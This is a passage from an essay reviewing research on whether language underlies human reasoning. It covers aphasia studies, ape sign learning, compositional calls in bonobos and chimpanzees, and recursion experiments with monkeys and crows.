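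Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language network shows little activity during arithmetic, logic, reading computer code and thinking about other people's minds. Other brain areas handle these tasks. The "multiple demand network" responds to many kinds of difficult problem, and damage to it impairs the ability to solve new ones. A separate network handles reasoning about what others think. *Communicating without a functioning language system* (Willems, Benn and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier scanning study in which part of that network responded when communicating took more effort, but not when the language was harder. The traditional language areas showed the opposite pattern.

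In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested logic more thoroughly. In one task, people saw how a list of numbers had changed and worked out the rule, such as reversing the list. Working out a rule activated the language network slightly more than applying a known rule, but this difference was only about a sixth as large as the difference between reading sentences and reading made-up words. In another task, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. The language network responded strongly to these problems, which people had to read, but no more strongly to hard ones than to easy ones.

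That comparison could miss a contribution that language makes equally to easy and hard problems. Shape puzzles avoid this limitation because they contain no words, and the network did not respond significantly more to hard puzzles than to easy ones. Kean and colleagues suggest that language is too vague and ambiguous to be a good format for logic. They also acknowledge that a scanner might miss brief uses of language. A scan can show that an area is active during a task, but not whether the person could do the task without it.

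### What can people with severe aphasia still do?

In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) studied three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. The men could not reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man". The researchers tested whether the men could still do sums in which order also matters, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59. The table shows how many answers each man got right.

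| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken sentences to pictures (of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtraction in both orders (of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Division in both orders (of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Multiplication (of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Sums with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The sums with brackets tested nesting. Working out the brackets first in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) gives the correct answer, 6, while ignoring them and working from left to right gives 24. Only seven of the men's 52 combined mistakes on these sums were of this kind, so most of their errors did not come from missing the structure. The men could also keep producing numbers larger than 1 but smaller than 2, although P.R. found this harder than the others.

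S.O. had been a university professor with advanced mathematical skills, so he is hardly typical, but S.A. and P.R. had no such background. The men still knew many words. Each matched at least 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture, although S.A. and S.O. could not name any of the pictures aloud. The results are therefore strong evidence that adults can calculate without grammar, but weaker evidence that they can do so without any words. All three men also read digits perfectly, and digits are invented symbols that they had learned from other people.

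People with severe grammar problems can also still reason about other minds. *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning in a patient* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2006) describes a patient, PH, who had severe problems with grammar, including with sentences inside sentences, such as "Mary thinks that it is raining". Some psychologists believe children need such sentences to understand false beliefs. PH was still almost perfect at working out what somebody wrongly believes, and did almost perfectly on a nonverbal test of what one person believes about another person's belief. Varley and colleagues had earlier reported two similar patients.

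Kean and colleagues later gave logic tests to two men with profound aphasia, S.A. and G.S. S.A., aged 78, appears to be the same man Varley had tested at 57. S.A. worked out 19 of 25 number-list rules, and G.S. worked out 39 of 40. Neither score differed significantly from those of healthy people of similar age. On a standard test of reasoning with shapes, S.A. solved 25 of 30 problems and G.S. solved 26, which would put them above roughly 99% and 96% of people their age, respectively.

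These scores are strong evidence against the idea that logic requires the ability to understand and produce sentences. But nobody reports how well the men did before their illnesses, so they may have lost some ability and still scored above average. Such severe aphasia is also rare, so the evidence comes from very few people, and much of it seems to come from S.A.

People can also have language without strong reasoning. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that causes intellectual disability, have nearly typical language. *Logic and felicity in the face of intellectual disability* reports that they interpreted "not all" correctly 86% of the time and other logical words at least 90% of the time, compared with 99% for other adults. Language therefore can't be a complete source of human intelligence, and something else has to make use of it.

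### Why do many people with aphasia reason badly?

Studies of larger groups have found that reasoning is often impaired along with language. The review *Inner Speech* describes an experiment with 107 people who had had strokes in the left side of the brain. They did matrix puzzles, picking the piece that completes each pattern. Those with aphasia did worse than the others, especially when they had to work out how shapes were related and could not match them by eye.

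After running that experiment, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) tried other tests in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*. In picture arrangement, a person arranges pictures into a story. In picture completion, the person finds what is missing from a drawing. The table shows average percentage scores for 60 stroke patients.

| Test | With aphasia | Without aphasia |
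|---|---|---|
| Arranging pictures into a story | 35 | 61 |
| Finding what is missing | 49 | 69 |
| Matching faces | 81 | 84 |

After the researchers adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and the amount of brain damage, only the difference in arranging pictures was statistically significant. In another test, patients had to discover a rule for sorting cards and notice when it changed. Those with aphasia found 2.6 of 6 rules on average, while the other patients found 4.4. Patients who understood speech better tended to find more rules.

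Baldo and colleagues think people use inner speech to keep track of a problem and check their progress. Patients who cannot understand or form meaningful sentences may also have disordered inner speech, but those who understand language and struggle to speak may still have inner speech. In one study of mainly such patients, 82% said they could hear in their heads the word they wanted. A patient who reasons well but struggles to speak may therefore still be thinking in words.

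Kean and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation. Language areas lie close to areas used for reasoning, so a stroke often damages both. In Baldo's picture tests, the brain damage averaged 136 cubic centimetres in patients with aphasia, compared with about 32 in those without it. Adjusting statistically for the size of the damage can't fully solve this problem, because its location also matters. The results also look less specific to reasoning when compared with the normal range. Five of the 37 patients with aphasia were clearly impaired at arranging pictures, but seven were clearly impaired at finding what was missing, which was supposed to need less reasoning.

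Damage to neighbouring areas could also plausibly explain some other cases. One form of dementia that affects language also impairs calculation. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* describes a study of 14 patients whose number skills were worse than healthy people's even after the researchers allowed for the patients' language problems.

The patients probably did not simply misunderstand the instructions. *Under pressure* points out that examiners normally explain one standard matrix test in speech, even though the puzzles contain no words. But Baldo's patients could usually do the first, easy problems. In the card test, only one of the patients with the type of aphasia that most affects comprehension failed to find any rule.

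Baldo's group also tested "Chelsea", who had no known brain damage. She was born deaf, lived with a supportive family and had no language or formal schooling until she was 32. She then learned many English words but hardly any grammar. On a children's matrix test, she solved every puzzle that needed only visual matching but just 20% of those about relations, close to the 17% expected from guessing among six options. She scored average or better at copying patterns with blocks, so she did not have trouble with every unfamiliar test. Her lack of schooling might explain part of her low score on relations, but her parents had only six and nine years of schooling and scored in the normal range on a harder version of the matrix test. Her case suggests that growing up without language can harm reasoning in ways that losing language later does not always do.

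### Do words help healthy people think?

Experimenters can also briefly interfere with inner speech by asking volunteers to repeat nonsense syllables or irrelevant words while solving a problem. Baldo and colleagues report that this impairs reasoning much more than tapping a rhythm does. Lupyan and colleagues describe a similar effect on learning rules and on attending to one feature of an object. Some people with aphasia also have trouble attending to one feature, such as noticing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Sorting objects by one feature means ignoring the others, and a word like "red" may help to keep attention on the right one.

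People with the same experience of a set of objects also learn categories more easily if the categories have names, or if the objects have parts that are easy to name. The experimenter controls who gets the words, so these results are better evidence of cause than a comparison between patients with different injuries.

Kean and colleagues raise two objections to experiments that study inner speech by having people repeat syllables while they do another task. First, unless the comparison activity is just as hard as repeating syllables, speaking may interfere only because it demands more attention. Second, repeating syllables mainly occupies brain areas that control and perceive speech, not the network that handles word meanings and grammar, so even a real effect might show only that people find it useful to rehearse sounds.

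These objections don't apply to the advantage of named categories. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that words can help, but say that other symbols, such as digits, can help in the same way. This is a good argument against calling language irreplaceable. But for most people, words are by far the largest supply of ready-made symbols, and people usually learn what the other symbols mean through words.

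### Can language build an ability and then become unnecessary?

Lupyan and colleagues argue that finding two abilities in separate brain areas does not show that they developed independently. With practice, parts of language processing become specialised, and the brain areas that handle them become separate from others. An adult could then reason without the language network, even if years of using language had helped that reasoning develop. One part of the brain can also affect a distinct part. Hearing a word, for example, can help someone see an object that would otherwise be invisible to them, even though vision is not a linguistic process.

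The ability to understand false beliefs may have developed this way. Lupyan and colleagues accept that people with aphasia have no pronounced difficulty with it, although deaf people who grew up without a language often do. They suggest that people learn about other minds largely by hearing what others think, and can later use this knowledge without language. If so, PH's success is compatible with the homesigners' failures.

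Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the language and reasoning networks are already separate in young children, and that deaf people who grew up without a language can still learn mathematics and reason about causes. The evidence from children is limited because it begins at about age four, when most children have been talking for years. Researchers know little about how the language network forms between six months and three years, since children of that age are hard to scan. Fedorenko and colleagues also acknowledge that language deprivation harms many aspects of cognition and delays some kinds of reasoning.

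The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Lupyan and colleagues do not claim that people think in English or any other language, and Kean and colleagues accept that language can help people learn abstract ideas and hold on to intermediate results. They still disagree about how much language helps. Nobody has measured the effect well, especially in childhood, when it could be greatest.

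### What does this mean for the comparison with animals?

If language only communicates thoughts, its advantage is social, and a single person must think better than a single ape because of greater raw ability. That would favour the capacity account of individual intelligence. Steven Piantadosi co-wrote both the paper with Fedorenko and the defence of the capacity account with Cantlon, and the two fit together well. Fedorenko and colleagues think that several brain networks expanded during human evolution, including those for planning, reasoning and understanding others, and that the language network was only one of them. They still credit language with much of civilisation, because it made cumulative culture possible.

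Even then, language would affect what one person can do alone. S.A. could calculate without grammar, but he had learned arithmetic from other people before his illness.

If language also improves thinking, the two explanations in this debate partly overlap. Skalse treated language and somewhat higher intelligence as separate advantages. But if words help children to notice relations, learn rules and direct their attention, part of the difference in intelligence between humans and animals comes from language. We couldn't subtract that part as a fixed amount, because how much language helps depends on the brain that learns it. Chimpanzees that learn symbols, for example, still don't reason like human adults.

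## Can animals combine signs into new meanings?

Some chimpanzees have learned symbols for "same" and "different", and the bonobo Kanzi could follow spoken English. But a combinatorial language also requires putting words together into new messages, or understanding such messages from others. Researchers have looked for this ability in trained apes and in the calls of wild animals.

### What did Nim do with his signs?

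The home-raised chimpanzees Gua and Viki may have failed to learn speech partly because apes have poor control over their voices. So later researchers taught apes hand signs or keyboard symbols. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his colleagues taught signs to a young chimpanzee called Nim. By the time he was nearly four, Nim knew 125 signs and had combined them thousands of times. Terrace at first thought that some of the combinations were sentences, but by 1979 he and his colleagues had changed their minds.

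Children usually add information as their sentences get longer, for example going from "eat" to "eat banana" and then to "Daddy eat banana". Nim's longer strings mostly repeated the same few signs, as in "eat drink eat drink". His longest had 16 signs but only five different ones: give, orange, me, eat and you. Videotapes also showed that he often copied signs his teacher had just made, and seldom signed unless the teacher had signed first.

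Nim's performance may not be the best an ape can do. About 60 teachers worked with him, and many of his lessons took place in a bare classroom. Other apes seem to have done better. *Overlooked evidence for semantic compositionality and signal reduction in wild chimpanzees* cites experiments with Lana, a chimpanzee who used a keyboard, as proof that trained chimpanzees can understand and produce at least some compositional messages.

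### How well did Kanzi understand English?

The best evidence comes from what Kanzi understood. In a study published in 1993, the psychologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues gave about 660 spoken requests to Kanzi, who was eight, and most of the same requests to Alia, a two-year-old girl. Many of the requests were odd, so Kanzi could not rely on what people usually do with the objects. He carried out about 72% of them correctly, compared with 66% for Alia. He did about as well when two requests differed only in word order, such as "Pour the Coke in the lemonade" and "Pour the lemonade in the Coke".

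The linguist Robert Truswell later found an exception in these data. When a request joined two nouns with "and", Kanzi was right only 22% of the time, while Alia was right 68% of the time. Asked to give someone the water and the toy dog, for example, he handed over just the dog. Limited memory alone doesn't explain this, because the requests about Coke and lemonade also named two things. In those requests each noun has its own role, so a listener can match words to roles one at a time, but a listener must combine "the water and the dog" into a single unit before it can fill a role. Because there were fewer than 20 requests joining nouns with "and", and Kanzi was only one ape, this is only tentative evidence of what he lacked.

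Vocabulary is a clearer difference. Kanzi used at most a few hundred symbols, about the number of words a typical two-year-old can say. But a six-year-old understands around 10,000 words, and adult English speakers know tens of thousands, according to Popular Science's *By combining screams, chimps seem to know 400 ‘words’*. Isabelle, the girl who grew up in a dark room, learned more than 80 words a month once her training began, while Nim learned about three signs a month. Isabelle was older than Nim, and people counted their words by different standards, but neither fact could plausibly explain a nearly thirtyfold gap.

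### When does a combination have a new meaning?

Trained apes show what apes can learn from people. To find out what apes do without that teaching, researchers have studied whether wild animals combine calls, and they distinguish two kinds of compositionality. In the trivial kind, each part simply adds its own meaning. The University of Zurich's *Bonobos Combine Calls in Similar Ways to Human Language* gives the example of "blond dancer", someone who is both blond and a dancer. In the non-trivial kind, one part changes the meaning of the other. A "bad dancer" is someone who dances badly but isn't necessarily a bad person.

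"Blond dancer" is trivially compositional because a blond dancer who is also a doctor must be a blond doctor. "Bad dancer" is nontrivially compositional, since a bad dancer who is also a doctor may be an excellent doctor. The distinction matters because an animal needs no rule for combining calls to produce trivial combinations. If it has one call for danger and another for "come here", it conveys both messages by making both calls.

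### What did researchers find in bonobos?

In 2025, Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend reported in the journal *Science* that bonobos have both kinds of compositionality. Berthet had spent five months recording bonobos in a reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For every call, she filled in a checklist of 336 items, such as whether the caller was feeding and whether another group was nearby. She also noted what the caller and its audience started, continued or stopped doing over the next two minutes.

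The researchers inferred each call's meaning from the circumstances that accompanied it. Berthet explains in ScienceAlert's *bonobo communication reveals a stunning kinship to human speech* that if a bonobo always sets off after making a certain call, the call probably means "I will travel". By this method, a peep means roughly "I would like to…" and a whistle "Let's stay together".

The researchers then placed the calls on a five-dimensional map, on which calls are close together if bonobos use them in similar circumstances. Each call type's position is the average of all its recordings, and the distance between two positions measures how much their meanings differ. A pair counted as compositional if the two calls differed in meaning, the pair differed in meaning from each of them, and its meaning derived from theirs. It was non-trivial if its meaning was also more than the sum of its parts.

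Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Structure without semantics* and counted seven single calls and 19 kinds of pair. Four of the pairs met all three conditions, and three of those were non-trivial. One was a peep followed by a whistle, which bonobos use in tense social situations. Another was a high hoot followed by a low hoot. Zimmer (2025) reports in The New York Times that a bonobo makes the high hoot to get the attention of others far away and the low hoot when it is excited. Berthet thinks the pair may mean something like "Pay attention to me because I am in distress".

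### Does the bonobo result hold up?

One objection is that nobody knows what the calls mean to bonobos. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language of bonobos has characteristics that were previously thought to be exclusive to humans*, the primatologist Klaus Zuberbühler, who once supervised both Berthet and Townsend, points out that they inferred all the meanings from context. He thinks researchers will eventually have to ask the bonobos themselves, which in practice means playing calls to them and watching how they respond. The neuroscientist Thierry Chaminade adds that the checklist describes situations as people see them, and that bonobos may see them differently.

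The pairs might also be idioms, as the computational linguist Shane Steinert-Threlkeld suggests in Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*. The meaning of an idiom such as "break a leg" can't be worked out from its words. Berthet and her colleagues reply that the meanings of their pairs are mathematically related to the meanings of the parts, but Berthet admits they are not sure what the pairs mean.

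In *Compositionality in human and animal communication* (2025), the linguist Nathan Klinedinst argues that a relationship of this kind isn't enough. Two calls may often have occurred together because both were useful in a certain situation, until animals came to treat the pair as a single fixed signal. Its meaning would then be related to the meanings of the two calls, even though no animal works it out from them. Better evidence would be a rule that holds across many combinations. In English, "bad" changes the meaning of "dancer" in the same way as it changes that of "singer", and "fast" works similarly with both.

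The bonobo data can hardly show such a rule. The four pairs contain only eight calls in total, and all seven call types appear at least once, so at most one type can appear in two pairs. We therefore can't tell whether a call makes the same contribution wherever it occurs.

Wartel and colleagues raise a more basic problem with the statistics. They created 10,000 artificial datasets in which random yes-or-no answers replaced Berthet's observations, so the calls had no meaning. The original method should have produced a significant result in about 5% of these datasets, but it produced one in 34.5%. When the researchers also kept the gaps in the original data, the figure rose to 84.3%. One reason is that the method treats distances as independent even when they share a call. Some pairs also had as few as five observations, from three bonobos.

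Wartel and colleagues then shuffled the labels showing which call was which in the real observations. In about 26% of the shuffled datasets, the types of call separated at least as well as they did with the real labels. They conclude that the study provides no statistically significant evidence for compositionality in bonobos.

However, their second test covers all 26 call types at once, so it could miss a real effect in a few pairs. It also finds no significant link between single calls and their circumstances, although other research has repeatedly found that particular ape calls go with particular events. The data may be too sparse, and the checklist too full of irrelevant items, to show real links. The reanalysis therefore leaves the bonobo result unproven, but it does not show that bonobos lack compositionality.

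### How do chimpanzees use pairs of calls?

In *Versatile use of chimpanzee call combinations promotes meaning expansion*, Girard-Buttoz, Neumann and colleagues (2025) used a shorter list of 22 events, such as feeding, travelling and greeting. They recorded 4,323 utterances by 53 wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast and studied 16 pairs of calls, each used by at least ten individuals.

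They measured the distance between calls by comparing how often each call or pair occurred during each event. If one call occurs only during feeding and another only during travel, the distance between them is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. If two calls occur during the same events in the same proportions, the distance is zero. A pair far from every single call may have a new meaning, while a pair close to both its parts may add their meanings together. The table shows which pattern best fitted each pair, though the support was weak for some.

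| Pattern | Number of pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New meaning | 3 | Hoo + pant, mostly while nesting |
| One call narrows the other's meaning | 3 | Panted hoo + scream, mostly while travelling |
| Both meanings added | 2 | Hoo + grunt, mostly while feeding |
| Mixture of these patterns | 3 | Hoo + panted hoo |
| Same use as one of the calls | 2 | Grunt + panted grunt |
| No clear pattern | 3 | Grunt + hoo |

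The most striking pair is hoo and pant. A chimpanzee that hoos is usually feeding, travelling or resting, and one that pants is usually approaching another, playing or being friendly. Chimpanzees combine the two calls almost only around nests, where they rarely make any call on its own. But the combination is an idiom, like "break a leg". Such combinations let chimpanzees communicate more things, but each new meaning has to be learned or inherited separately.

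Pairs in which one call narrows another's meaning look more like "bad dancer". Chimpanzees often scream when another attacks them, but they never made the panted hoo and scream pair in that situation, so the scream does not seem to add its usual meaning. Narrowing alone is weak evidence of this, because "blond" also narrows "dancer" in "blond dancer". Klinedinst notes that only one pair clearly fits each of the two compositional patterns, while several others fit more than one pattern. Order also seems to matter at least sometimes, because two of the four combinations that the chimpanzees used in both orders had a different pattern of use when reversed.

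### Do listeners understand the combinations?

Playing recordings to animals avoids some of the guesswork, because researchers can see whether listeners respond differently to a pair of calls than to either call alone. Leroux and colleagues (2023), in *Call combinations and compositional processing in wild chimpanzees*, tested two calls this way in Uganda. Chimpanzees make an "alarm-huu" when something surprises them and a "waa-bark" to summon others during a hunt or a fight. The chimpanzees combined the two when the researchers pulled a fake snake across their path. According to Zimmer, chimpanzees that heard the pair from a loudspeaker looked towards it for almost a minute, compared with a few seconds for either call alone.

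The listeners clearly treated the pair differently. But hearing "danger" and "come here" from the same place may be enough for them to infer that a dangerous animal is nearby and the caller wants help, which would be trivial compositionality at most.

Bonobos can also combine information from longer series of calls. They have five food calls, none of which is a good guide to the food's quality. Clay and Zuberbühler (2011), in *Bonobos Extract Meaning from Call Sequences*, taught four bonobos to find kiwis in one place and apples, which they liked less, in another. They then played the bonobos series of four calls from another bonobo that had found one of these foods. The listeners could judge from a series which food the caller had found, but they would only need to notice which kinds of call were more common, without any rule about how calls combine.

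The best playback test uses a combination the listener has never heard. Someone who knows "bad dancer" and "mopper" will understand "bad mopper" the first time they hear it, so they can't have memorised it. The biologist Toshitaka Suzuki and his colleagues tried something similar with Japanese tits, small birds that combine an alert call with a recruiting call to summon others to mob a predator. They replaced the recruiting call with that of a related species living in the same forests, and the tits responded much as they did to their own combination.

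This seems to show that the Japanese tits were following a rule. But Klinedinst points out that European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of an American species they have never met, so the Japanese tits may also have been responding to a familiar quality in the sound. He suggests repeating the test with Japanese tits that have never lived near the other species. Nobody has reported an equivalent test with wild apes.

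### Do apes learn how to use their calls?

People have to learn their words, which is why languages can keep adding new ones. Biologists used to believe ape calls were instinctive, according to Popular Science's *Baby chimpanzees blow ‘raspberries’ because adults do it first*. In November 2026, Antoine Valet and colleagues published evidence that chimpanzees learn when to use some of their sounds. *Chimpanzees learn when to use some of their calls*, a summary from the Max Planck Society, says the meaning of the "raspberry" sound is learned rather than inherited.

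Researchers studied raspberries and other sounds that chimpanzees make with their mouths but not their vocal cords. They compared 91 chimpanzees in four wild communities and four groups at a sanctuary in Sierra Leone. In the wild communities, 97% of these sounds occurred during grooming. Sanctuary chimpanzees that had grown up mostly without adults also used them while feeding, playing, resting or fighting.

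The Brighter Side of News' *Chimpanzees learn vocal communication much like humans learn words* describes a sanctuary group that an adult chimpanzee joined. In 2022, about two years after its arrival, the adult made 14 of its 15 sounds while grooming, but the group as a whole still made them in several situations. By 2024, every group member that made these sounds did so while grooming.

This is good evidence that company affects how chimpanzees use the sounds, but the researchers did not decide which animals grew up with adults. The sanctuary chimpanzees had lost their families and differed from wild ones in many other ways. The researchers also have no observations of the group from before the adult arrived. The chimpanzees were learning when to make a sound they could already make. Chimpanzees have great difficulty learning entirely new calls, so this kind of learning would not by itself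 give them a growing vocabulary.

### Is the difference composition, or composition without limit?

The neurobiologist Johan Bolhuis told Zimmer that we can learn nothing about the evolution of language from the bonobo study, because compositionality also requires rules for building phrases and larger units. Townsend replied that pairing calls may have been a first step towards this, though he also thinks what bonobos do is orders of magnitude simpler than human language.

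Nearly everyone agrees that the known combinations are limited. Bosshard, in *From Call-ocations to Combinatorial Communication*, observes that most proposed examples in animals involve only two calls. The Taï chimpanzees combine their 12 calls into hundreds of longer sequences, but researchers know little about what those sequences mean. Even if every ordered pair of different calls had its own meaning, 12 calls would provide only 132 two-call messages. A child who knows 100 adjectives and 1,000 nouns can form 100,000 adjective-noun phrases with a single rule, and each new noun adds another 100.

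Phrases in human language also have no maximum length. Klinedinst's example is "great grandmother", to which a speaker can keep adding "great". Anyone who knows the rule can understand a longer phrase than any they have heard, so they cannot have learned all such phrases one by one. Researchers have found nothing like this in the meanings of animal calls, and they have not seen wild apes steadily add new calls to their repertoire.

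Kanzi's behavior makes it hard to claim that only humans can combine signs into new meanings. He carried out unfamiliar requests, including some in which only the word order showed what to do, and this is stronger evidence of composition than any of the wild calls provide. However, he grew up with people and their symbols, and he understood much more than he could say. An ape brain can therefore learn some composition, even if wild apes make little or no use of it.

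The most likely difference is that humans can combine signs into new meanings without limit. This fits Skalse's version of the language account, since he defined combinatorial language by its unlimited new messages. It also fits the capacity account, which predicts that apes will have partial success at anything people do. The two accounts differ on what removed the limit. It could have been a new ability, such as joining words into a unit that can itself be joined to others. Kanzi's responses to "and" may show that he lacked this ability. Or it could have been enough extra memory and learning speed for humans to take an ability that apes already have much further.

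## Can animals learn nested structure?

Nesting, or recursion, is the best-known candidate for a new ability that removed the limit on human messages. In 2002, Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch suggested in *The Faculty of Language* that recursion may be the only part of language unique to humans. Other animals would share the rest, such as hearing, memory and many concepts. Chomsky later reduced the uniquely human part to a single operation, Merge. If he is right, language depends on something that a species either has or lacks, as Skalse's one-shot advantage requires.

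### How does Merge build a sentence?

In a commentary on Beckers and colleagues' *No evidence for language syntax in songbird vocalizations*, Suzuki and Matsumoto (2024) describe Merge as a capacity to combine two linguistic items, such as two words or two phrases. The result is also an item, so Merge can apply to it again. The table shows how Merge builds a short sentence in three steps and then places it inside a longer one.

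| Step | Merge joins | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "the" and "dog" | the dog |
| 2 | "saw" and "the dog" | saw the dog |
| 3 | "Mary" and "saw the dog" | Mary saw the dog |
| 4 | "that" and "Mary saw the dog" | that Mary saw the dog |
| 5 | "thinks" and the result of step 4 | thinks that Mary saw the dog |
| 6 | "John" and the result of step 5 | John thinks that Mary saw the dog |

An animal that could join two words but not reuse the result would never get past step 1. If it could reuse the result, it would have no fixed stopping point, so there seems to be no halfway stage. But every speaker eventually runs out of memory, so people and other animals might share the operation but differ in how many times they can apply it.

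### Why does nesting need more memory?

Linguists classify grammars by how much memory a learner needs to recognise the strings they produce. The pattern (ab)ⁿ gives ab, abab, ababab and so on. To check such a string, a learner only has to remember whether the last letter was an a or a b, however long the string is. Linguists call a grammar regular if a learner needs only a fixed amount of memory to recognise its strings.

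The pattern aⁿbⁿ gives ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, with as many b's as a's. Suppose a learner's memory can be in only five different states, and we give it strings of one to six a's. At least two of these six strings must leave it in the same state. If two a's and five a's do, the learner can't tell them apart, so if it accepts aabb it will also wrongly accept aaaaabb. A larger fixed memory fails in the same way on longer strings. Grammars that need a memory that grows with the string are called supra-regular.

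The sentence "The mouse the cat chased ran" has the same shape. Two nouns come first and two verbs follow, and the last noun goes with the first verb. This is called centre-embedding because one clause sits in the middle of another. A listener could handle it with a stack, a memory in which the last noun added is the first removed, like plates in a pile. In *The representation of recursive center-embedded and cross-serial sequences in children and adults*, Ferrigno and Carey tested whether people use a stack.

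Most human sentences have no more than two levels of centre-embedding, according to *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (Liao, Brecht and colleagues, 2022). Researchers cannot observe unlimited nesting in any species, so they look for signs that a subject has learned the rule from short examples.

### How can a learner fake success?

In an early test, Fitch and Hauser played tamarin monkeys and human adults sequences of the form aⁿbⁿ, in which a number of sounds of one kind are followed by the same number of another. The people could tell these from sequences with a simpler pattern, but the monkeys couldn't. Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, point out that nothing in the aⁿbⁿ sequences linked a particular a to a particular b, so subjects could succeed by counting the two kinds of sound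 or noticing how often one kind switched to the other.

People seem to have relied on the number of a's and b's rather than how they were paired. In later experiments with similar methods, people did not notice when sequences had the right number of a's and b's but paired them wrongly. Ferrigno and colleagues think that studies claiming to find recursion in birds had the same flaw.

They therefore used brackets, which come in pairs. Subjects learned to touch four brackets on a screen in the order { ( ) }, and then another four in the order { [ ] }. The test combined the two inner pairs, which the subjects had never seen together. The researchers rewarded or accepted any order, so that subjects couldn't learn the answer during the test. The table shows the orders that different strategies would produce.

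| Order of touches | Type | Strategy that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| ( [ ] ) | Nested | Close the most recently opened bracket first |
| ( [ ) ] | Crossed | Remember only that opening brackets come early and closing ones late |
| [ ] | Side by side | Follow each bracket with the one that came next in training |

A subject that remembered only the brackets' positions would give nested answers by chance about as often as crossed ones. So the best sign that a subject has learned to nest is that it gives clearly more nested answers than crossed ones.

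### How did people, monkeys and crows do?

Ferrigno and colleagues tested American adults, American children aged three to five, three rhesus macaques, and adults from the Tsimane', an Indigenous people in Bolivia. The Tsimane' adults had little schooling and had never seen brackets. Liao and colleagues later gave the same task to two carrion crows. Random touching would produce a nested order about 8% of the time, because two of the 24 possible orders are nested.

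| Group | Nested answers, % of all trials | Nested answers, % of nested and crossed answers |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | 93 | At least 93 |
| Tsimane' adults | 63 | 74 |
| American children | 43 | 72 |
| Crows | 38 | 68 |
| Macaques, first test | 26 | 48 |
| Macaques, after two more lists | 25 | 72 |

At first, the macaques gave about as many crossed answers as nested ones, so they had probably learned only which brackets came early and which came late. After training on two more lists, their nested answers clearly outnumbered their crossed ones. This was because crossed answers fell from 50 of 180 trials to 19 of 200, while nested answers became no more common. One monkey, Coltrane, mostly put the pairs side by side, but the other two chose nested orders over crossed ones 48 times to 15.

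The researchers then gave the monkeys 30 lists of new brackets. On the first five trials with each list, before any feedback on the right order, only one monkey, Beyoncé, clearly preferred nested answers, giving 34 nested and 16 crossed. Ferrigno and colleagues conclude that a monkey can learn a nested rule and apply it to new symbols. Cantlon and Piantadosi co-wrote the paper, which suggests, in keeping with their capacity account, that limited working memory explains part of the difference between the species.

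Learning speed differed much more than the test scores. The monkeys needed an average of 1,368 trials to learn each of the first two lists, while the children included in the results learned each list within about 20. An experimenter had shown the children the order first, and the researchers left out 15 children who did not learn it. Even so, the gap is very large. All the human participants also spoke a language with nested phrases, so their readiness to nest could come from years of practice.

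Without extra lists, the crows preferred nested answers, giving 80 nested and 38 crossed answers in 212 trials. Liao and colleagues then made the task harder by using three pairs of brackets. Only six of the 720 possible orders are nested, so guessing would produce one less than 1% of the time. The crows gave nested answers in 579 of 1,343 trials, or 43%.

### Had the crows learned to nest?

Critics think a mixture of simpler strategies could explain the results with two pairs. A bird might peck the two opening brackets first, because opening brackets came early in training. It might then peck the closing bracket that had always followed the second opening bracket, and finish with the one that was left. The sequence would look nested, although the bird had never represented one pair inside another.

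Liao and colleagues included some lists of three pairs that are hard to solve by remembering positions. In these lists, two of the pairs had occupied the same position in training, such as two outer pairs, so the crows could not use position to decide which to put outside the other. They gave nested answers in 31% of these trials, compared with 65% of trials where position could help. The lower score suggests that they relied partly on position, but 31% is still far above chance.

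The psychologist Arnaud Rey is not persuaded. In Scientific American's *Crows Perform Yet Another Skill Once Thought Distinctively Human*, he points out that the closing brackets had borders in both studies, so the animals could have learned that symbols with borders come last. Liao replies that the crows would then have given as many crossed answers as nested ones, and they did not. This answers the point about borders, but not Rey's broader claim that animals can learn such orders by linking one symbol to the next.

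Rey thinks that such links may explain human recursion too. *The language faculty that wasn't* makes the related argument that people's ability to process nested sentences grows gradually out of a general skill at learning sequences. If so, showing that crows use simple learning would not separate them from people. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists suggest a new layer to crows cognitive complexity*, however, Chomsky told the Wall Street Journal that neither the monkey study nor the crow study convinced him that animals understand recursion.

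A better test would train subjects on two pairs and then give them three, since a subject that has learned the rule should be able to apply it again. Liao and colleagues trained the crows on three pairs before testing them with three, which they defend by noting that even children struggle to extend a nested pattern to a deeper level. In *Discovery of a Recursive Principle*, people predicted where boxes would appear in sequences with one, two or three levels, but only about 40% then got the first four-level sequence right. Failing such a test therefore wouldn't prove that an animal lacks recursion, but passing it would be stronger evidence than the bracket experiments provide.

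Macaques have passed a test of this kind with a different task. Jiang and colleagues (2018) trained them to reproduce a series of locations in reverse order, which also requires a stack because the last location must be reproduced first. The monkeys could then reverse longer series without further training. But they needed extensive training to learn the task, and preschool children learned it much faster.

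These experiments make it hard to claim that no animal can learn any nested pattern. They are weaker evidence about Merge, because neither the brackets nor the locations had any meaning. A crow that puts one pair of brackets inside another has not built a message whose meaning depends on the nesting, as the meaning of "John thinks that Mary saw the dog" does.

### Do animals notice regular shapes?

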